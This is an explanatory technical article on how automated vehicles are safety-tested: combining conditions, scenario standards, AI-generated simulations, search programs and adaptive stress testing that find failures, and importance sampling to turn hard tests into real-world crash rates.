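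Common kinds of crash dominate the reports. In the California set, Alam and colleagues classified 266 crashes, or 27.4%, as rear-end collisions involving a stopped automated vehicle. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes an algorithm that grouped 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses by human drivers without being given any categories. Its groups closely matched a list of pre-crash situations that the US transport department already used, including rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes. This suggests that the algorithm works, and that collections of crash videos mostly contain familiar kinds of crash.

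A developer's fleet logs include near misses and awkward moments that never become reports, along with the sensor data, but these events are hard to find. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said that less than 1% of the data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew. Motional built a machine-learning tool to search its video, audio and lidar recordings. Outsiders see much less of this information. California makes companies report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving or a test driver takes over, but it did not give them standard categories for the causes. U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that the detail varied substantially between companies.

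Traffic recordings come from cameras, often on a drone or a pole, that film everyone on a stretch of road. Researchers extract each road user's path and use these paths to set realistic ranges for a logical scenario, such as how fast people walk when they cross between parked cars. However, an overhead camera does not capture what a car's own sensors would have picked up, and a few days of footage from above an intersection will contain hardly any crashes. Czarnecki notes that even studies that follow ordinary drivers for months or years typically record only dozens of crashes and serious near-crashes.

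Czarnecki uses public videos because people upload unusual events. That bias helps find hazards, but it makes the videos useless for estimating how often those hazards occur. A thousand clips of furniture falling off trucks might show a thousand separate incidents, or only twenty that were widely reposted.

Olson, the May Mobility chief executive who came up with the disco ball, objects to the idea of collecting edge cases. He told Tech Brew that it resembles Pokémon and doesn't work very well, because new rare situations keep turning up. He wants cars that can reason about situations they have not seen. But developers still need to test whether a car can do that, and the obvious way is to use unfamiliar scenarios.

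### Combining ordinary conditions

Engineers can list conditions using both analysis and records. The pedestrian example is dangerous because several common conditions occur together, so engineers also need a way to combine the listed conditions.

If a scenario has ten factors, such as the car's speed, the sun's height and the road surface, with four possible values each, testing every combination would require 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. At one minute per case, a single simulator would need about two years.

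In pairwise testing, the most common kind of combinatorial testing, engineers require only that every pair of values from two different factors appears in at least one test. Low sun must appear at least once with a wet road and at least once with each of the four car speeds, but it doesn't have to appear with every combination of speed and road surface. Any two factors have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, and a single test contains only one of them, so at least 16 tests are necessary.

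The same 16 tests would also have to cover every pair of values for all the other pairs of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs of factors, which gives 45 × 16 = 720 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these, so 16 tests would be enough only if no pair appeared twice. With four values per factor, that is possible for at most five factors. For ten, a program usually builds the set one test at a time, adding whichever test it can find that covers the most missing pairs, and ends up with a few dozen tests out of about a million possible ones.

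Pairwise testing doesn't guarantee that every combination of three or more factors is tested. Three factors have 64 combinations of values, so a set of 30 tests leaves at least 34 untried. Four factors have 256, so the same set misses at least 226. Suppose the car brakes late only when the sun is low, the car is heading towards it, the pedestrian wears dark clothes and the road is wet. The tests will include low sun with a wet road, but the pedestrian in that test may be wearing a bright yellow coat. Engineers can instead require every triple to appear, which takes at least 64 tests and usually more than a hundred.

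Pairwise testing also misses values between the listed ones. If the listed speeds are 8, 10, 12 and 14 m/s, it skips the range in which the car in the original 18 m example goes from stopping just short of the pedestrian to hitting her. Search programs can explore these gaps by using the result of one test to choose the next. Pairwise testing also leaves out the order and timing of events unless engineers include them as factors, and it leaves out any factor that nobody has thought of.

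A claim of "100% coverage" means little unless the reader knows what was counted. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) reports 100% coverage for more than 1,000 simulated scenarios with a car and a pedestrian or cyclist. Five parameters were divided into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values, and full coverage meant that each value appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen tests could achieve that. Covering every pair of values from different parameters would take at least 72 tests (9 × 8), and 1,000 different tests would cover less than 7% of the 15,120 possible combinations. The paper also reports that 87% of the combinations identified as critical were tested, which is more informative.

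### Foreseeable and preventable

Combining conditions can produce far more scenarios than a developer should be expected to handle. ISO 34502, a 2022 standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, sorts them by whether they are reasonably foreseeable and whether they are preventable. A scenario is foreseeable if a developer should have expected it within the operational design domain (ODD), for example because its values fall within the ranges seen in traffic data. It is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided the crash.

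| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseeable** | The ADS should avoid the crash. A pedestrian steps out 30 m ahead. | The ADS should reduce the harm. A pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. |
| **Unforeseeable** | The developer should learn from the event and add it to later tests. A new kind of vehicle, unlike anything in the data, darts out from behind the van. | No test can reasonably demand a safe outcome. The road collapses under the car without warning. |

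Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on the driver chosen for comparison. A driver travelling at 13.4 m/s with a 1 s reaction time needs about 26 m to stop, so she could not avoid hitting a pedestrian who appears from behind a parked van 22 m ahead. A more careful driver who had slowed to 11 m/s because of the van would stop in under 20 m. If a standard uses the faster driver, the collision counts as unpreventable even for an ADS that never slows down for parked vans.

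ISO 34502 also groups the causes of dangerous scenarios by the part of the driving task that they disturb:

- Perception disturbances, such as low sun, dirt on a lens or a vehicle blocking the view, prevent the system from sensing its surroundings properly.
- Traffic disturbances come from other road users, for example a car that cuts in or brakes hard.
- Vehicle control disturbances, such as ice, crosswind or a sloping road, keep the car from following the path it has planned.

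This grouping helps engineers be systematic. For lidar, they can go through everything that might absorb, scatter or deflect a laser pulse. For highway traffic, they can list the positions around the car and how a vehicle in each position might move. The grouping is less helpful for hazards that combine conditions from different groups. Low sun, a pedestrian stepping out and a wet road each belong to a different group, and a developer who tested them separately might miss a failure that happens only when they occur together.

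The standard's scope is narrower than this example implies. According to BSI, the British standards body, it applies to limited-access highways and leaves out misuse, the interface with human users and cybersecurity. Applying its reasoning to a city street therefore goes beyond that scope.

DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), a method paper from the French transport ministry, explains that the EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving names some compulsory tests, including a crossing pedestrian and a vehicle ahead that slows down. Manufacturers must also generate scenarios to cover other reasonably foreseeable critical situations, including failures, within the system's operational design domain (ODD).

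### Scenarios written or drawn by AI

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to write scenarios as code that a simulator can run. Chandra Shekar and Arab start with a hazard analysis, describe each dangerous situation in a structured template and have a language model write the program for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. For 200 generated scenarios, they report that 94.2% of the code ran without syntax errors, 91.5% matched the intended description and 89.3% contained all the required elements. (The first and last of these percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of scenarios, so it is unclear exactly what the authors counted.)

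Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) start from crash reports. Their pipeline converts a report into Scenic, a programming language for describing scenarios, and runs variations of the scenario in the CARLA simulator against Autoware, an open-source driving system. Across 2,000 variations, Autoware committed violations that included crossing lanes and running red lights. This is stronger evidence that generated scenarios are useful, because they revealed misbehaviour in a real driving program, though only in simulation.

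Language models also make things up. *SAFE* (2026), a paper on rebuilding crashes from reports, says that they often hallucinate and lose the structure of the map, which leads to unrealistic roads and vehicle behaviour. Its method has the model retrieve reference material and check its own output. Crash reports make the problem worse because they omit much of the fine detail. If a distance is missing, the model will usually fill in a believable number, and nobody can tell from the finished scenario which numbers came from the report.

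All of this code still needs a simulator that contains suitable objects. A learned world model removes that requirement by generating what the sensors would record next as the car moves through a scene. It is a neural network trained on large amounts of video. Waymo (2026) introduced the Waymo World Model on February 6, 2026 (Bloomberg, *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout*, 2026). It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and produces lidar data as well as camera images.

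Engineers can control the Waymo model in three ways. They can change how the car drives, for instance to see what would have happened if it had not yielded. They can change the layout of the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also describe what they want in words, such as snow on a street lined with palm trees. Waymo shows examples with a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. Waymo says the model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data its own car would have recorded, which would let engineers use public videos like Czarnecki's as tests.

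Older tools reconstruct a recorded drive in 3D and let the car take a slightly different route through it. Waymo says these reconstructions break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because the recording has no data to fill the gaps. It says its own world model generates the missing parts convincingly. Nvidia's open-source simulator, AlpaSim, offers neural rendering of camera images and roughly 900 reconstructed scenes, according to NVIDIA's *What are the best tools for testing autonomous vehicle behavior* (2026). That page is marketing, and it describes the realism of the images without measuring it.

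The evidence for world models is much weaker than the demonstrations suggest. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with its announcement. Language models have been tested, but mostly on whether their code works. Neither kind of evidence establishes that the generated events are the ones a car is likely to meet. It is also hard to establish whether generated sensor data would affect the driving software as real data do, especially for something like an elephant, which no Waymo lidar has ever scanned.

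World models also don't fully solve the problem of unforeseen hazards, because a person or another program still has to think of what to simulate. Waymo's engineers got an elephant because they asked for one, and the model saved them the work of building it.

### Is it plausible?

A developer can now generate more strange scenarios than it could ever run, so it needs a way to decide which ones to test. The easiest check is whether a scenario is physically possible. No pedestrian can go from standing still to 3 m/s in a tenth of a second, because that requires an acceleration of 30 m/s², about three times that of gravity. Two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, and the sun is never due north at noon in Phoenix. A program can check all of this when a scenario consists of explicit positions and speeds. With generated video, engineers first have to recover those numbers from the images.

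Physical checks remove impossible scenarios but let through almost any that are only unlikely. To judge likelihood, engineers fit a statistical model to traffic recordings and calculate the probability of a scenario's values. The result can be badly wrong for the rare values that matter most. Suppose recorded pedestrians walk at 1.4 m/s on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s. A normal distribution fitted to them gives a chance of less than one in 10 billion that someone moves at 3 m/s or more. People run across streets every day, but the model treats this as practically impossible because it describes only walkers.

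An event's absence from the data is also weak evidence that it is rare. If an event does not occur in 10,000 km of recordings, the zero-failure formula for test driving shows, at 95% confidence, only that it happens less than about once every 3,300 km. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, could still encounter it up to 450,000 times a year. A likelihood threshold for discarding scenarios therefore has to account for fleet size, and the recordings have to be long enough to support that threshold.

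Where data are lacking, developers rely on expert review. A traffic officer may know that people run for a bus at a particular stop, and a road engineer may know that a certain drain floods. But experts can be confidently wrong about things they have never seen. A single genuine video can show that manholes do explode, so Czarnecki's recordings are a useful check on experts' judgement.

Reviewers also have to decide what to do with the scenarios they reject. Czarnecki discards combinations that are implausible or irrelevant within a particular ODD. DGITM recommends carrying every generated scenario into the later risk analysis, where analysts may label it "implausible" or its consequences "not serious." This adds paperwork, but the labeled scenarios are useful when circumstances change. A robotaxi developer in Phoenix can reasonably mark black ice as implausible, but if it deletes the scenario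 and later expands to Boston, it will have to identify that hazard again.

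## How do search programs find scenarios that cause failures?

A search program uses the result of each simulated test to choose the next one, so the tests move towards situations that the car handles badly. Engineers call this falsification, which means searching for any scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. A developer with more scenarios than it can run could instead pick some at random, but the car would pass most of those tests easily.

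*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), by Corso and colleagues, separates falsification from the related tasks of finding the most likely failure and estimating how often failures happen, which requires different sampling methods.

### Turning a requirement into a number

A pass-or-fail result gives a search program little information. A car that stops 10 m short of a pedestrian passes, and so does one that stops 1 m short, although the second came much closer to a crash. Engineers therefore score each test with a number, often called robustness, that is positive when the car meets the requirement and negative when it doesn't.

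For the pedestrian behind the van, a suitable number is the distance at which she appears minus the distance the car needs to stop:

*ρ* = *d* − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*

With the speed and braking used earlier (13.4 m/s and 7 m/s²), this becomes *ρ* = *d* − 13.4*t* − 12.8. If she appears 30 m ahead and the car reacts in 0.5 s, *ρ* is about 10.5 m. The search then runs as follows:

1. Engineers choose which values the program may change, and within what ranges. Here these are the distance *d* and the reaction delay *t*.
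2. The simulator runs one scenario with the driving software and returns *ρ*.
3. An optimiser, a program that looks for the inputs with the lowest output, picks new values. Moving the pedestrian to 26 m lowers *ρ* to 6.5 m, so it tries shorter distances, and then longer delays.
4. At 20 m and 0.6 s, *ρ* is −0.9 m, which means that the car needed 0.9 m more road than it had. The program saves this failure and either stops or looks for others.

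The delay is part of the car's response, so a real search would disturb the sensor data and let that cause the delay. Treating the delay as an input keeps the arithmetic short.

The optimiser needs only the inputs and the result, so engineers can use it on driving software whose inner workings they cannot analyse, such as a neural network. This is called black-box testing. However, a search that finds no failures does not prove that the car is safe, because it may have missed some. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this kind of search with formal verification, which can prove that a mathematical model of the system never breaks a requirement. Formal verification is difficult for large systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model first.

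### Choosing the next test

Random search chooses each scenario without using earlier results. It is easy to run on many computers at once and does not favour any part of the range of scenarios. But if one scenario in 30,000 causes a failure, random search needs about 30,000 runs to find each failure.

Evolutionary search starts with a group of scenarios, perhaps a hundred, and keeps the most dangerous ones. It makes new scenarios by combining these (the distance from one with the delay from another) and by changing values slightly at random. This works with many parameters but usually takes thousands of runs, and the scenarios can all end up as variations of one failure.

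Bayesian search fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts *ρ* for untested scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program then tests scenarios where the predicted *ρ* is low or very uncertain. This suits slow simulators because it needs few runs, but it becomes difficult with many parameters. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a method that finds failures while mapping their distribution, then identifies the most likely one.

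In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent chooses the pedestrian's next move several times a second during the run and receives a score that depends on how the run goes. Over many runs, it learns which moves lead to a crash. This method suits failures that develop over time, for which there are too many possibilities to list. Ten possible moves at each of 50 time steps give 10⁵⁰ different runs. However, training can be slow and unstable.

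*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) compares four methods on Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving system, in the SVL Simulator. In the test scenario, taken from a database of real crashes in China, the automated car follows another car that slows down. The scenario's four parameters are the two cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's deceleration. Dividing these into steps gives 60,480 concrete scenarios, and each method could run up to 11,000 tests.

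Two of the methods used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a less dangerous scenario so that the search can leave one cluster of crashes and find another. Zhou's new version also checks untested scenarios near each new candidate.

| Method | Tests that ended in a crash | Share of the crashes found by any method |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.4% | 25% |
| Genetic algorithm (evolutionary) | 13.5% | 77% |
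| Simulated annealing | 13.6% | 78% |
| Simulated annealing, new version | 23.0% | 97% |

The new search clearly beats random testing, but it probably found about 70% of all the crashes rather than 97%. The 97% is a share of only the crashes that at least one of the four methods found, about 1,920 according to the published figures. Since 4.4% of the random tests crashed, there should be roughly 2,600 crashes among the 60,480 scenarios. (The new search's 23% crash rate seems to refer to about 8,100 distinct tests, because 23% of 11,000 would be more than 1,920.) The comparison also covers only a straight, dry road in clear daylight, so it provides little evidence about searching for rare conditions.

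### The most likely failure

Engineers have limited time to study failures, so they may prefer to find the most likely one. To do this, they need a probability distribution for each input. Suppose that, in recordings of the street, the distance at which pedestrians emerge is normally distributed, with a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 2.25 m. Suppose also that the car's reaction delay is independent of this distance and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 s and a standard deviation of 0.1 s.

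Let *x* be the number of standard deviations by which the distance is shorter than average, and *y* the number by which the delay is longer than average. Then

*ρ* = 10.47 − 2.25*x* − 1.34*y*,

and the car crashes when 2.25*x* + 1.34*y* exceeds 10.47. The relative likelihood of a pair of values is proportional to e^(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2), so it depends only on how far the pair is from the average case. The most likely failure is therefore the point on the crash boundary nearest to *x* = 0, *y* = 0. Its distance from there is

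10.47/√(2.25² + 1.34²) = 10.47/2.62 ≈ 4.0 standard deviations.

This point has *x* ≈ 3.44 and *y* ≈ 2.05, so the pedestrian appears at about 22.3 m and the car takes 0.70 s to react.

Neither of these deviations would cause a crash alone. If the pedestrian appears at 22.3 m and the delay is normal, the car stops 2.7 m short of her. If she appears at 30 m and the delay is 0.70 s, it stops 7.7 m short. Without extra delay, she would have to appear at 19.5 m to cause a crash, which is about 17 times less likely than the two deviations occurring together.

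A search for the worst crash finds a different scenario. If the program can choose distances down to 10 m and delays up to 1 s, the lowest *ρ* is −16.2 m, at those limits. The car hits the pedestrian at full speed before it begins to brake. Under the assumed distributions, this case is about 10¹⁹ times less likely than the failure at 22.3 m. Engineers also learn little from it about the car's reactions, since no car with these brakes could stop from 13.4 m/s within 10 m, even with no delay.

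However, the answer is only as accurate as the distributions. If the standard deviation of the delay were 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s, the most likely failure would be at 25.7 m and 0.96 s, only three standard deviations from normal conditions.

### Adaptive stress testing

In a longer simulation, something can vary at every time step. The pedestrian may speed up or turn, and the sensors may misjudge her position by a different amount each time. Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely sequence of such disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues developed it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time *t* and *s*ₜ is the state of the simulation, the aim is to

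maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

Engineers decide what counts as a failure. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) gives collisions and near misses as examples. A reinforcement-learning agent then chooses the disturbances and receives a reward:

- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at each step before the end, so that unlikely disturbances cost more
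- a fixed bonus, which may be zero, if the run ends in a failure
- minus the miss distance if the run ends without one

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so among runs that end in a failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely.

The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large enough that the most likely crash outscores every run without one. In the pedestrian example, the log-probability term is −(*x*² + *y*²)/2, leaving out a constant that is the same for every run. It is 0 for the average case and −8 for the most likely crash. If there is no bonus for a crash and the penalty is one point per metre of miss distance, the average case scores −10.5 and the crash scores −8. But if the pedestrian appears at 24.9 m and the car reacts in 0.63 s, the car stops 3.6 m short and the run scores about −7. The search would then return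 that near miss instead of a crash.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoided this with a penalty of 10,000 points plus 1,000 per metre. The distance-based part helps the agent before it has caused any crash, because it shows which runs came closer to one. Without it, the agent may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They used Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising situations from earlier runs and explores onwards. It found failures without the distance penalty in pedestrian scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

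*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the process as a loop. The agent sends disturbances to the simulator, which applies them, simulates the car's response, and returns the disturbances' likelihood and whether a failure has occurred. The agent uses the resulting reward to improve its choices.

Lee and colleagues make these choices with Monte Carlo tree search, in which each branch of a tree is a disturbance that the program has tried in a particular situation. It usually follows the branch with the highest value of

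*Q* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*),

where *Q* is the average total reward after taking that branch, *N* is the number of visits to the situation, *n* is the number of times the program has tried the branch, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours branches that it has rarely tried. From time to time the program adds a new branch, and beyond the edge of the tree it picks disturbances at random until the run ends.

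Many simulators do not let another program read or reset their internal state. Lee and colleagues' search works without this access by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same run, so the search can return to any earlier situation, and engineers can reproduce a failure, by replaying the seeds that led to it.

In an experiment by Koren and colleagues, a simple driving program approached a crosswalk at 25 mph. The agent controlled the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and the errors in the car's measurements of them. Tree search and deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network to choose these disturbances, both found collisions in all three starting layouts, but the paths from deep reinforcement learning scored better in each.

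Deep reinforcement learning also needed fewer simulator steps than tree search in two of the layouts, about 16% and 6% as many, but it needed about 43 times as many in the easiest one. These figures leave out the team's allowance for repeated runs, which multiplied the average for tree search by 100 and made deep reinforcement learning appear to need less than 0.2% as many steps in the first two layouts.

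The score in this experiment was also a substitute for the true log-probability. Koren and colleagues used −log(1 + *M*), where *M* is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how far a disturbance is from the average in standard deviations. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), also by Corso and colleagues, uses the same distance because of its relation to the log-probability. For normal distributions, one disturbance with *M* = 4 lowers the log-probability by 8, while four disturbances with *M* = 1 lower it by only 2. With −log(1 + *M*), the single large disturbance lowers the score by 1.6 and the four small ones lower it by 2.8. The substitute can therefore rank one violent swerve above several mild and more probable movements.

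AST can also underestimate how likely lasting disturbances are. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent. If glare shifts a position measurement by one standard deviation for ten steps, the search counts ten separate errors and subtracts 5 points. But if the glare is a single event that causes the same error at each step, the search should subtract only 0.5. To avoid this, engineers can make the glare part of the simulator's state.

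When developers update their software, they can use a variant called differential AST to look for failures that the update introduced. It runs the old and new versions in parallel and searches for the most likely scenario in which only the new one fails. Such failures may take weeks to show up in a fleet's driving record.

### Keeping adversaries close to normal traffic

An adversary is a simulated road user that a program steers towards causing a failure. AST needs a probability for everything an adversary does, and a normal distribution is a crude model of how a street full of drivers behaves. Newer methods learn from recordings what ordinary traffic looks like. Many use a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until realistic vehicle paths remain.

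*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steers a few vehicles towards a collision while the diffusion model is generating their paths. It limits how far this moves the traffic from what the model would normally produce by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the pedestrian example, shifting the centres of both normal distributions to the most likely failure, without changing their spread, gives a KL divergence of 4²/2 = 8, the same as the loss of log-probability in AST.

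The team tested simple planners in a traffic simulator, using scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. Their method caused a collision in 60% of runs, compared with 51% for STRIVE, the best earlier method. Vehicles left the road in 0.14% of runs, compared with 3.3% for STRIVE, and the traffic's speeds and accelerations were closer to real ones. The lead over STRIVE in collisions may be smaller, since the complete method caused them in 57% of runs in another of the paper's experiments. On a second dataset, nuPlan, the collision rate was 79%, compared with 57% for the only other method tested.

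Guo and colleagues also used the adversaries to improve a rule-based planner. After they retrained it on the scenarios it had failed, its failure rate fell by 30% to 37.5% in scenes not used in the retraining. However, collision rates alone can mislead. A partly learned planner crashed half as often as the rule-based one, but at an average impact speed of about 20 m/s instead of 2 m/s.

A test can still be unfair when its traffic is kept close to normal. The other vehicles may accelerate and turn like real ones but head for the car being tested at every opportunity, which real drivers do not do.

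### Did the car have a chance?

A common objection to adversarial testing is that anyone who controls the other road users can force any car to crash. For example, Lee and colleagues describe an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Counting such crashes as defects is the false rejection that Li and colleagues criticize.

Preferring likely disturbances doesn't fully answer this objection. In two of the three crosswalk layouts, Koren and colleagues found that the pedestrian was to blame, for instance by walking towards the car, and they admit that these crashes gave no guidance on improving the driving program. The crash in the third layout was useful because it showed that the program ignored people until they were in the road, so the team suggested making it watch for people beyond the kerb. They also recommended counting only collisions for which the car was responsible.

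Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, put this into practice. After a collision, they keep the adversary's path fixed and replay the scenario with a reference driver, a model of a careful and competent human, controlling the speed of the tested car. If the reference driver avoids the collision, they attribute it to the automated system. They applied this check to several methods on nuScenes:

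| Method | Collisions that the reference driver avoids | Time steps with physically unrealistic adversary motion |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.4% |
| Rule-based interception | 21.1% | 73.1% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.9% |
| CARS, the team's own method | 88.7% | 0.04% |

The objection therefore applies to much of the earlier work, but it does not rule out adversarial testing. CARS addresses it even though its published reward has no term for responsibility. The reward is higher for adversaries that approach steadily, which usually leaves time to brake, and the replay with the reference driver happens afterwards.

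The share of attributable collisions depends on the reference driver. With two other models, it was 80% and 97%, and all three models avoided 74% of the collisions. The share fell to 57.5% on a dataset of roundabouts, partly because the reference drivers can only brake and many conflicts there come from the side. The experiments used research planners, and all the adversaries were vehicles. Xiao and colleagues say pedestrians and cyclists would need their own rules.

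The most likely failure in the pedestrian example would likewise be attributable to the car if the reference driver reacts in 0.5 s, but not if the driver takes 1 s. A collision is "attributable" if a careful driver would have avoided it, even if the other road user also behaved badly.

### Hundreds of failures, a few causes

Search programs can also find the same problem repeatedly. For example, a hundred crashes with pedestrians at slightly different distances may all come from one flaw. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one.

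*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by analysing the driving software's code. The planner in Apollo, a self-driving system, sorts driving into 14 situations, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. The team extracted 80 possible transitions between these situations from the code and combined the ones their simulator supported with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. An evolutionary search then varied the details of each combination, checking for collisions and for cars that stopped moving or failed to complete their trip, which a collision check alone could miss.

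In 20,635 tests, the search found 520 cases of hazardous behaviour. Kim and colleagues grouped these into 156 distinct cases and traced them by hand to 15 root causes. They wrote patches for four of the causes, which removed those problems without apparent side effects. Working repairs are better evidence that a search is useful than a high collision rate is. But the tests exercised only 63% of the decision outcomes in the planner's code, so the rest may contain other flaws.

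### What engineers at one carmaker thought

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at an unnamed carmaker to assess 17 research papers, 16 of which were about generating critical scenarios. The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and their company already used techniques similar to some of them. They particularly valued a method that calculates the hardest scenarios a car could still handle, because differences between systems are clearest near that limit.

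The practitioners were more doubtful about two reinforcement-learning methods designed to make a car break as many requirements as possible. They found one method's scenarios hard to interpret and questioned whether the scenarios from either method were realistic. They also doubted that changes to individual pixels in a camera image correspond to anything a real camera would record. But they took seriously a test in which a pedestrian wore a specially patterned T-shirt. They had seen similar problems in practice, when someone's clothes blended into the background and the system partly or entirely missed the person.

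Other obstacles were more practical. Even simple scenarios have many parameters, and several methods need a long chain of separate tools. Many of the company's own scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely change, so a search program has little to vary. These views come from one company, and the practitioners had seen presentations of the methods but had not tried them.

They also asked for a common framework for comparing methods, and the results for STRIVE illustrate the need for one. In Guo and colleagues' experiment on nuScenes, STRIVE ranked second of six for causing collisions. Xiao and colleagues used the same dataset with a different planner and ranked it last for collisions that a careful driver would have avoided.

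## How can hard tests give a real-world failure rate?

The share of runs in which a search program makes a car crash is no guide to how often the car would crash in traffic. In simulations at the University of Michigan, Liu and colleagues found that the open-source driving system Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the tests in which someone crossed away from a crosswalk. They left out the easiest versions and tested the hard ones most densely. Multiplying 79% by the number of people who cross a street each year would therefore greatly overestimate collisions. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn more generally that probabilities may be misleading when testers accelerate the testing process.

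To turn a list of failures into a real-world failure rate, engineers need to know how much more often each scenario occurs in the test than in real traffic. Importance sampling uses that ratio to correct the failure count.

### Weighting each crash

Let *p*(*s*) be the probability of scenario *s* in natural traffic and *q*(*s*) its probability in the test. Let *I*(*s*) be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a crash, *μ*, is a sum over all scenarios:

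*μ* = Σ *I*(*s*) *p*(*s*) = Σ *I*(*s*) [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] *q*(*s*).

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q* leaves the sum unchanged but lets us read it as an average over scenarios drawn from *q*. Engineers can draw *n* scenarios from *q*, give each crash the weight *w* = *p*/*q* and each safe run a weight of zero, and take the average. (For continuous quantities such as distance, integrals replace the sums.) If a test produces a scenario 1,000 times as often as traffic does, a crash in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as every crash that can happen under *p* can also happen under *q*.

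In the pedestrian example, the most likely crash (22.3 m, 0.70 s) lies four standard deviations from the average case (30 m, 0.5 s). If the conditions are normally distributed, about one in 31,600 encounters falls beyond the crash boundary.

The number of runs needed to estimate this depends on how much the weights vary:

(relative error)² = (average of *w*² / *μ*² − 1)/*n*.

In plain simulation, *q* equals *p* and every crash has a weight of 1, so the average of *w*² is *μ*. The term in brackets is then 1/*μ* − 1, or about 31,600, and getting the relative error down to 10% takes about 3.2 million runs.

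Now suppose engineers centre the sampling on the most likely crash and leave the spread of both quantities unchanged. With *x* and *y* again counting standard deviations of shorter distance and longer delay, the weight of a crash is

*w* = e^(8 − 3.44*x* − 2.05*y*).

If the pedestrian appears at 21.5 m and the car takes 0.72 s to react, *x* is 3.78 and *y* is 2.2. The car crashes, and the weight is about 1/13,000 because the test produces this pair of values 13,000 times as often as traffic does. About half of all runs end in a crash. The average of *w*² is 5.5 times *μ*², so the term in brackets falls to 4.5 and about 450 runs are enough for a 10% error. Those runs contain roughly 225 crashes with an average weight of 1/15,800, so the estimate is again 3.2 in 100,000.

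This is a rate per encounter. To convert it to a rate per mile, engineers also need to know how often a car encounters a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. If it encounters one every 1,000 miles, it would have this kind of crash about once in 32 million miles. Any error in the encounter rate changes the crash rate per mile by the same proportion.

### A second region of failures

Suppose the car's perception software has another flaw, a false-alarm filter that wrongly discards pedestrians whom the car detects unusually quickly at unusually long range. The car then also crashes on the other side of the average case, starting at about 37.7 m and 0.30 s. This point is also four standard deviations from the average, so the true crash probability doubles to 6.3 in 100,000.

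Engineers who centre their sampling on the nearer crash region will get a failure rate of about 3.2 in 100,000, half the true rate. They will miss the far region because the chance that any one run lands there is about 6 in 10 million billion. The 450 runs will still contain the usual number of crashes, their weights will vary by the usual amount, and the calculated error will be about 10%. Repeating the whole test won't reveal the mistake, because it will give nearly the same answer.

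The estimate is still unbiased, but this is no help in practice. With enough repetitions, a run would land in the far region, and its weight of at least 26 billion would make up for all the earlier shortfalls. Reaching a true relative error of 10% this way would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. When failures lie on both sides of a normal distribution and the sampling covers only one side, the true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer. The error engineers calculate from their results grows far more slowly, so the test looks more efficient than it is.

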